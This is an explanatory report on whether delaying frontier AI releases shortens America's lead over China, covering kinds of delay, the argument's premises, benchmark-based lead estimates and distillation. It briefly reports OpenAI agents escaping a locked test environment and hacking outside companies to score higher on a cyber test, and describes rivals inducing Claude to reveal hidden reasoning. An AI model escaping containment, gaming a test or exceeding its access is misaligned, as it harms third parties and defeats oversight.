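# Does delaying frontier AI releases cost a country its lead? The argument, its assumptions and its critics

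## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The American companies have usually been ahead. Many American officials, executives and commentators conclude that the country should not hold its best models back, even for a month, because Chinese developers would use the time to catch up and the result would be worse for everyone. Their opponents answer that a short delay would do little harm, or that rushing is the greater danger. People on both sides use "delay" to mean several different things, which are easier to tell apart for a reader who knows how a model gets from a data centre to the public.

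### From training to release

In a training run, the developer of a frontier model feeds enormous amounts of text, code and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, to adjust the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until it performs well. "Compute" means the computing power available for training and running models. Governments have found it easiest to intervene in compute because few firms can make the most advanced chips. Their main instrument is export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of American policy, traces these controls to October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed sweeping restrictions on China.

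Before an AI company releases a model, which means making it available to outside users, its staff usually use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Testers inside and outside the company also probe it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Most American developers release a model through an app or a paid connection to their own servers, and can later withdraw it. Others, including several leading Chinese companies, publish open-weight models, which they can't withdraw because anyone can download the parameters and run them.

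The stages overlap, and a company can keep a finished model from the public for months while its own researchers use it every day.

### Four kinds of delay

In a pre-release review, a government or outside body tests a model before the public can use it. The United States already had voluntary reviews through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. It has agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a larger voluntary scheme, under which the government can vet the most advanced models for up to a month. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier over concerns that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS News'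 *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

Staged release means giving access to selected users first and to the public later. The June order also provides for this. A developer and the government can together choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the government has access for up to 30 days before the partners do. The public could therefore wait more than a month in all. The order does not require a licence, and a developer may decline the whole procedure.

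Pacing means deliberately developing more capable models at less than the maximum possible speed, without stopping. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the employees had signed a statement in late July asking the US government to help build the tools for such a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They did not ask for one now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* identifies the key sentence as the one about the competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down on its own.

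A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable models. OpenAI paused its training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

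Reviews and staged releases keep a finished model from outsiders, while its developer goes on using it and training the next one. Pacing and pauses slow the development of the next model. Public debate often fails to distinguish the four. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, likened the mood of that August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler conceded that the comparison is imperfect, mainly because the AI companies have no formal agreement to slow down. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about a rival country, because the ban on overtaking is what lets racing drivers slow down without losing their place.

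### The six premises

Defenders of the argument rarely spell out every step. With the United States as the country in front, it runs as follows.

1. The lead is short. The best American models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones, not years.
2. Delay shortens it. While the leader holds back, the rival draws closer.
3. The rival will not slow down. Chinese developers will keep going at full speed whatever American developers do.
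4. Lost ground is hard to regain. In the strongest version, a country that loses the lead never gets it back.
5. The leader shapes the outcome. Having the best models brings military power, economic power or influence over the rules, and with it a large say in how the world uses AI.
6. The outcome is better if the United States leads.

It follows that delay makes the outcome worse. "Worse" can refer to at least three kinds of harm, and speakers switch between them. The military harm is that a hostile government gains better weapons, cyberattacks or intelligence. The economic harm is that other countries come to buy and build on Chinese technology. The safety harm is that the most powerful systems end up with developers who take less care to control them. A delay can reduce one harm while increasing another. For example, a month of testing might reduce a company's sales but also stop it from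 releasing a tool that criminals could use.

The first five premises are not specific to the United States. A Chinese official who thought China was ahead, or nearly so, could replace the United States with China in the sixth and reach the same conclusion about Chinese delays. If both governments reason this way, neither slows down, even if each would prefer that both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies.

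The conclusion needs every premise, so a critic has to refute only one. A month's delay hardly matters if the lead is three years, the gap stays the same if the rival also slows down, and the loss is temporary if a lost lead is easy to win back. Suppose someone thinks each of the six premises is 80 percent likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Assuming independence is too harsh, because a person who expects AI to transform warfare within a few years will probably accept the fourth and fifth premises together. A defender can also reply that a one-in-four chance of handing lasting military superiority to a dictatorship is reason enough to hurry. That reply has force, but it turns the argument from a proof into a weighing of risks, which has to include the benefits of delay.

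That weighing also depends on the length of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading country stops just before it would build something dangerous and uses its lead to do safety research. If the rival is two years behind, the leader can stop for slightly less than two years and still arrive first. On this view, a lead is worth having partly because it allows delay, and a country that never uses any of its lead this way gets no safety from being ahead. The blogger admits a weakness in the idea, which is that nobody may know how long the lead is or when the dangerous moment has come.

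### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 advertisement

In the spring of 2023, the claim became a standard reply to calls for a pause in AI development. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

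Objections to the pause came within days. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted Daniel Castro of the industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who objected to "allowing China to gain an advantage". The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected for a different reason: only governments could make every team stop, and having them do so would be terrible innovation policy. A week later Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview, however, he said that the concerns might be understated, and he feared a race to the bottom in which companies "rush to release without knowing what we're doing".

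Castro and Schmidt treated the proposal as an American pause, although the signatories had asked for one that included everybody. This was partly fair, since the letter contained no plan for bringing Chinese companies in. The organisers replied in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. They gave no figure for the lead, but Alexandr Wang, a prominent advocate of racing, later wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023. If he was right, a six-month pause would not have closed the gap, as the organisers said, but it could still have closed a good part of it, which is all that the second premise requires.

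People who feared AI made the same objection more carefully. Everyone in the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised thought AI was dangerous, yet the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. One reason was what the blogger called "burning timeline in a race". If America pauses and China does not, America resumes where it left off, with China closer behind. Companies that care most about safety would likewise lose ground to the others, because they are the most likely to comply with a pause. This version of the argument rests entirely on concern for safety.

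That June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the optimistic version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. In his view, the Chinese leadership sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad (Andreessen, 2023). He also dismissed the idea that AI might turn on people, writing that a machine will no more decide to kill its owner than a toaster will (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Andreessen thus supports the fifth and sixth premises and leaves almost no reason to delay a release, since guarding against an imaginary danger has no benefit. Readers who find the toaster comparison unconvincing, as Schmidt presumably would, cannot accept his conclusion unchanged.

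Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made a version of the argument in October 2024, when he warned an audience of officers that the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead". People who quote it often miss that Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, was talking about how fast the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopted AI, not about late releases. He said a country could have the best models and still lose to one that deployed its own faster. In the same speech he endorsed testing the most advanced systems before the public gets them, and argued that such work speeds up adoption because people are slow to use systems they distrust. His example was the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster.

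Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that America must win the AI war. The letter behind it, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, made five requests: increased and redirected government spending on AI, workforce preparation, federal agencies ready for AI by 2027, cheap energy, and rules that protect safety without stifling innovation. The proposed rules included testing frontier models against standards written by a federal agency. Wang did not ask for faster releases. In an interview reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025), he said, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one ..."

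Among the best-known statements of the argument before 2026, the replies to the letter were about a halt to training, and the two most often associated with Washington were about government adoption and spending. Sullivan and Wang both accepted tests on frontier models. None of these statements shows that waiting a month to release a finished model shortens a country's lead by a month.

### Who gains from the argument

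The claim has also been useful to the companies that make it. Marc Andreessen said in 2023 that, in his experience, officials who begin a meeting hostile to technology companies want those companies to succeed as soon as someone mentions China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*).

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of how the companies used the argument. It begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it; one official later concluded it was a sales pitch. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task.)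 In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir, a data-analysis company, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is the case closest to the question of release delays. It would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by Andreessen's firm urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The same argument had earlier been used against a proposed halt in training, though a halt and pre-release tests may reduce a country's lead by very different amounts. By 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched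 a political fund to influence elections. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI.

Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere, and its evidence is consistent with that. The evidence shows that the argument benefits its advocates financially, but not that the argument is a pretext. The companies also disagree about which policies follow from it. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that America beats China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wants looser ones for the same reason. Each position suits the company's business, which is a reason for suspicion. Their disagreement also shows that the idea of a race settles little policy by itself.

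However, a claim can be true even if the person making it stands to profit from it. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do work, so regulators deal with the conflict by demanding trials. Wang's letter can be tested against evidence in the same way. Scale AI earned its money by preparing data for AI developers, and Wang urged the government to shift its spending from algorithms towards computing power and data. Readers should discount his word on that point and look at the spending figures. Albergotti went further and called it a huge mistake to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype, given how much being wrong about AI could harm the country. That potential harm is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

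The charge also applies to people on every side. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded think tanks that shaped the Biden export controls. And some people who accept much of the argument want to go slower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for pacing and still regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

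More useful criticism addresses a premise of the argument rather than the motives of the people making it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the step from leading in AI to dominating the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard also asks which capabilities make up a lead, how large the lead is, and how long it lasts.

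## How far ahead is the United States, and how is that measured?

Estimates of the US lead in 2026 ranged from about five weeks to almost a year. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that the lead was only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In July, just after Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. The new models explain some of the difference between the two judgements, but much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lead.

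### From test scores to months

To express a lead in months, an analyst gives models from both countries the same tests and plots each country's best score so far against time. Each line stays flat until a better model comes out. The analyst then takes the follower's current best score and finds when the leader first scored as high. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines at that score.

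*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a scale of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4. The first proprietary model to score at least as high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days, or 2.1 months, behind.

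The measured lag depends on the date of measurement. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. A follower's lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so measurements taken a month apart can differ by a month even if neither country has released anything in between.

Claude Fable 5.2 had by then raised the top score to 368, but the calculation only looks backwards, so it leaves out those extra 31 points. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, and in July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it around March 7, 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a 90 percent range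 of roughly nine to 14. The backward-looking gap on the same index was about five months. Officials who want to know how long an advantage will last need the forward-looking figure, but it is a forecast that assumes both countries' trends continue.

### Turning many tests into one score

A model may be excellent at mathematics and poor at breaking into computers, so analysts combine many tests, or benchmarks, into one index. The simplest way is a weighted average, which Artificial Analysis uses for its Intelligence Index. The alternative is item response theory, a statistical method that education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams.

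The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scores AI models on benchmark tasks as if they were students answering exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit the results. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. On the scale published in CAISI (2026), 200 extra points triple the odds of success, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 75 percent.

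The research group Epoch AI uses a related method for its Capabilities Index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes in more detail. This method adds a slope for each benchmark, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never less than four months and once reached 14.

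Some of the most quoted figures are percentages, which are a poor guide to how far ahead the United States is in time. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Stanford had described the difference as "effectively closed". China Daily, a state newspaper, also cited Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that suggest China was catching up rapidly, with the gap falling from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and around 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release.

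A small percentage gap in scores can represent months of progress, depending on the scale. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on Epoch's index, against 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi's score was less than 3 percent lower, but on the same index it was about five months behind. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, which is only 21 percent below Fable 5.

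### Why one model can be one month behind or five

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, ranks differently against American models depending on the benchmark. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, meaning the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists its Intelligence Index score as 57, compared with 59 for Sol and 56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

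scaling01 used those scores to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. The ends of each range come from the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi. Fitting smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 months on the second.

The two indexes measure different abilities. In the Intelligence Index, 58 percent of the score comes from short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works by itself over many steps. Kimi was strong at both. Epoch's index includes research-level mathematics, where Kimi trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. For general ability, scaling01 prefers Epoch's index and regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness. A trade official worried about foreign customers might reasonably prefer the Intelligence Index.

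An official worried about cyberattacks would look instead at tests of hacking ability. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious result, on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers get less than these results show. They gave no estimate of Kimi's lag in months. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the British institute had found a cyber lag of four to seven months for two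 earlier Chinese models, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro implied that it was about two months behind in April, while CAISI put the lag at about eight. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, with 97 percent against 100 on one of them, but it scored 44 percent against 78 on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. Although CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against picking tests that would make DeepSeek look bad. *How far behind are open models?* also found a larger gap on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed by eight to 10 months on private ones and four to six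 on public ones.

Tuning can't explain everything, though. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test of office work on which Kimi K3 scored 1543 points, second only to Fable 5 with 1574. The test's tasks require spreadsheets and other documents, and draw on thousands of input files.

The measured gap between two models can change even within one company's index when the tests change. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Kimi at 44 and Sol at 47 under version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, a gap of three points, up from two, though neither model had changed. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, did better against its contemporaries. The blogger Willison noted that it scored 55 when it came out, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. On Raschka's scale, K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1.

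### Which models count, and what they cost to run

All of these figures describe the public lead, the gap between the best released models. The internal lead is the gap between the best models each country has, released or not. It is harder to measure and may be longer or shorter than the public lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24. Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, reached the public on June 9. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had that level of ability three and a half months before the public did. Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise.

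Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the leading Chinese developers usually publish their weights. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the two groups since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Neither figure is strictly a gap between countries. A closed Chinese model could be ahead of every open one, which would make the American lead shorter than these estimates. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 by Raschka's method. Among open-weight models alone, China was about three months ahead.

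Two models with the same score may also need very different amounts of computing. The Progress Index uses each model's highest-scoring setting, regardless of cost. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Under version 4.3 of that index, with both models set to low effort, Kimi cost $1.15 per task and Sol $0.26. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI judged most comparable. The difference ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

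### Compute and adoption

The cost of running a model matters more to a country that is short of chips. The United States has roughly nine times as much total computing power as China, a much larger advantage than its lead of a few months in model quality would suggest. A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model and try more experiments while building the next one. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when its writer joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, said that China had built a great deal of computing capacity, but that its chips often use incompatible software, so developers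 lose time adapting their models.

China is ahead in adoption by at least one measure. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model there in the 30 days to early October, processing about 85 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which companies count usage. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third, and Tencent and Xiaomi also had models in the top 10. OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, and the figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures also measure text processed rather than money spent, which favours cheap models. Even so, a model that is months behind on the hardest tests can still be the one that many developers choose.

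### What share of the lead is one month?

If a one-month delay shortened the lead by exactly one month, the share of the lead lost would be one divided by its length in months. The table shows this share for the main estimates of 2026. One estimate is from Zhang Yaqin, head of an AI institute at Tsinghua, who told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, about one generation of models.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lead in months | One month as a share |
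|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 | 13% |
| Sacks, in Axios, June | Not stated | 6 to 9 | 11 to 17% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best models of each country | 7 (4 to 14) | 14% (7 to 25%) |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | 19 to 23% |
| Epoch AI, since January | Open-weight and closed models | 4 | 25% |
| Raschka, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 3.1 | 33% |
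| Zhang, in China Daily, October | Not stated | 2 to 3 | 33 to 50% |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | 62 to 82% |

The same error in measuring the lead matters more when the lead is short, because the share is the delay divided by the lead. A one-month delay is 13 percent of an eight-month lead, or between 11 and 14 percent if the estimate of the lead is off by a month either way. The same delay is 50 percent of a two-month lead, and the same error makes the range 33 to 100 percent.

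Errors of that size are realistic. The 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index ran from 153.9 to 158.2. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is about 1.2 points a month, so the range covers nearly four months of progress. The lead, with a central estimate of 5.3 months, could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.7 months, and one month would be 15 to 34 percent of it. If progress in 2026 was faster, at two points a month, that range narrows to 16 to 25 percent. Neither calculation includes the uncertainty in the American scores.

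CAISI's statistical error is smaller. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 1,260. If the best American models gained those 460 points in about eight months, 28 points correspond to half a month, and the share barely moves from 13 percent. With the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for itself, the lead would be two months and the share 50 percent. The choice of tests mattered far more here than the statistical error, and confidence intervals don't account for it.

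## How much of its lead does a country lose by delaying a release for a month?

A country that delays a release for a month loses a month of its lead only if its research stops for that month while its rival's continues. Holding back a finished model doesn't usually stop research, but it can do harm in other ways, and some people think that harm is large.

### The case for a large loss

In June 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam and the AI commentator Andrew Curran argued that staged American releases let open-weight followers close the gap. In a staged release, an American company gives a finished model to the government and a few partners while everyone else keeps using the old one. Chinese developers, who face no such wait, publish their next model in the meantime. By their reasoning, for a programmer in Jakarta who can't use the new American model, the American lead has shrunk by the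 full wait.

Events in July seemed to support them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 soon after the US government had temporarily restricted Anthropic's strongest models and told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. Fortune (2026) described K3 as a Mythos-level model that had arrived "months ahead of schedule", and suggested that Washington might loosen its controls in response. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, pointed out that Moonshot did not submit the model to the White House's 30-day review. It also said that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". If AI progress speeds up, a month's delay gives up more of a lead in capability than it did a year earlier.

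K3's timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Its training data reportedly ended in early 2026, so Moonshot had probably done much of the work before the American restrictions began. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so it arrived when the trend predicted. It was also not clearly a Mythos-level model: thezvi put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Most importantly, stopping the American public from using a model does not speed up training in Beijing.

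A delay therefore causes a lasting loss only if it slows the leader's own research, which it could do by reducing revenue, user feedback, talent or investment.

A new model brings in fees that help pay for chips. If the company delays its release by a month, it loses only the extra money the new model would have earned, because the old model is still on sale.

Customers also find faults that testers miss, and their requests help a developer decide which abilities to work on next. Chinese companies appear to value such usage data highly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one of its models to collect sessions from foreign programmers, which it then used for training. In a staged release, early partners provide some feedback, but from a narrower range of people.

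Researchers like to see people use their work, and some might leave a company that can't release it. Few would resign over a 30-day delay, but more might if nobody could predict how long a review would take.

Investment may be the most serious of these channels, because the companies build data centres years before the revenue arrives. Google's shares fell 4.4 percent and Nvidia's more than 2 percent on the day K3 launched, according to thezvi. The same post quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, arguing that open-weight models deter spending on new data centres. If delays leave the market to such models for longer, investors may expect lower profits and invest less in the next generation of models.

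A delay also helps research, a benefit its critics tend to leave out. Answering customers' requests to a popular model takes a great many chips, and the company can use some of those chips for experiments until it releases the model.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration only and comes from no published study. Let d be the length of the delay in months. Let p be the share of the delay that also slows the leader's research, so that the leader's later models are p × d months late. Let q be the share that passes to a follower that learns from released models. The follower has to wait longer for something to learn from, so its own later models are q × d months late. The lasting change in the lead is the follower's loss minus the leader's:

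(q − p) × d

A negative result means a shorter lead. Suppose the lead is seven months and the delay is one month. Seven months is the average lead that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, and Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited it in testimony to a House committee in April 2026.

| Case | p | q | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's research slows a little, and the follower loses nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 6.9 months |
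| The leader's research slows a little, and the follower has less to learn from | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.2 months |
| The leader's research stops for the month, and the follower loses nothing | 1 | 0 | 6 months |

A month's delay shortens the lead by a full month, or 14 percent, only in the last row, which describes a pause in research. In the top row, the loss is about three days, or 1.4 percent. In the middle row, the delay lengthens the lead because it slows the follower more than the leader. The two slowdowns cancel out when p equals q.

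Even if a country's lead were only two months, a one-month delay would reduce it by 5 percent using the values in the top row, rather than the 50 percent it would lose if the lead shrank by a full month.

The formula treats p and q as fixed, although a long delay probably does more harm per month than a short one. A company can get by on revenue from its old model for 30 days, but after a year without a new one it might have lost its customers and funders.

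### One month, or one month per model?

The formula describes the lasting change. The public lead also shrinks temporarily during the delay, because the best American model on sale is still the old one. A one-month delay takes up to a month off the public lead. When the company releases the new model, the public lead recovers, except for the lasting change.

The usual backward-looking measurements count the months between an American release and the Chinese model that matches it, so they show a dip in the lead only after the match. If a review moves an American release from August to September, a Chinese model that matches it the following January will appear four months behind instead of five. An analyst could easily attribute the smaller gap to Chinese progress in January instead of the delayed release.

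A permanent 30-day review shortens a country's public lead by one month in total, however many models are reviewed. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and would release them in months 0, 3, 6 and 9. With the review, it releases them in months 1, 4, 7 and 10. Each release is a month late, but the company still releases a model every three months. A public lead of seven months becomes six and stays there for as long as the rule lasts, even after 12 reviews.

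The delays add up, however, if the company doesn't start work on the next model until it has released the last one. In this case, where p equals 1, the releases come in months 1, 5, 9 and 13, so they are one, two, three and four months late. By the seventh model, the delay is seven months and the lead is gone. Frontier developers don't normally work this way. Anthropic's employees, for instance, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

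A small p hardly matters for a single delay, but its effect can add up under a permanent rule. If every review slows research by a tenth of a month and the follower learns nothing from American releases, ten reviews permanently shorten the lead by a month. If the follower does learn from those releases, each delay slows it somewhat as well, and the loss is smaller or disappears.

### How much does the leader's research slow down?

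Nobody has measured p. The closest substitute is Scott Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at the leading American proposals, which would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

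Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work at company salaries, and guesses that training GPT-6 will cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. With that 2 percent burden, if the United States could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger.

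Alexander also estimates that ten times as much compute adds one to two years of lead. If equal ratios of compute always add equal amounts of lead, the 2 percent is equivalent to three to six days. In the formula, a one-month delay causes the same loss when p is between 0.1 and 0.2.

The match is a coincidence, since Alexander was estimating the cost of tests and paperwork. The people he asked did count delay, but he doesn't say how long a delay they assumed, and they may not have considered a government holding up a finished model. His inputs are also rough guesses, and he wants such rules to pass.

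The same conversion gives a rough estimate of the effect of lost revenue. If holding back a new model cost a company a fifth of one month's revenue, a figure invented for this example, the company would lose 1.7 percent of its revenue for the year. If its computing budget shrank in proportion, its research would fall behind by three to five days, which again gives a p of between 0.1 and 0.2. A company that spends investors' money ahead of its revenue might not cut its budget at all. One that had to raise money during the month of the delay could be set back further.

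Alexander's main point is that selling advanced chips to China would shorten the American lead far more than safety rules would. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales would cut the American advantage in compute from at least ten times to about two. On his own scale, a fall from ten to two would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Even if he has underestimated the effect of safety rules by a factor of ten, chip sales would have the larger effect.

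### What a follower learns from released models

Whether q is larger than p depends mainly on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends questions and tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to answer in much the same way. The developer needs only paid access to the teacher, not its parameters. American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from distilling its models.

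The reasoning a teacher model writes out before it answers is more useful to a student model than the answer alone. Anthropic therefore shows customers only a summary of the reasoning, along with a coded reference to the full text. Anthropic said in its September report that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the references, opening new sessions and inducing Claude to turn the references back into the full reasoning.

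A developer can also use the teacher as a judge. The student writes several answers to each question, and the teacher picks the best one. The developer then trains the student on those answers, so the student improves without copying any of the teacher's text.

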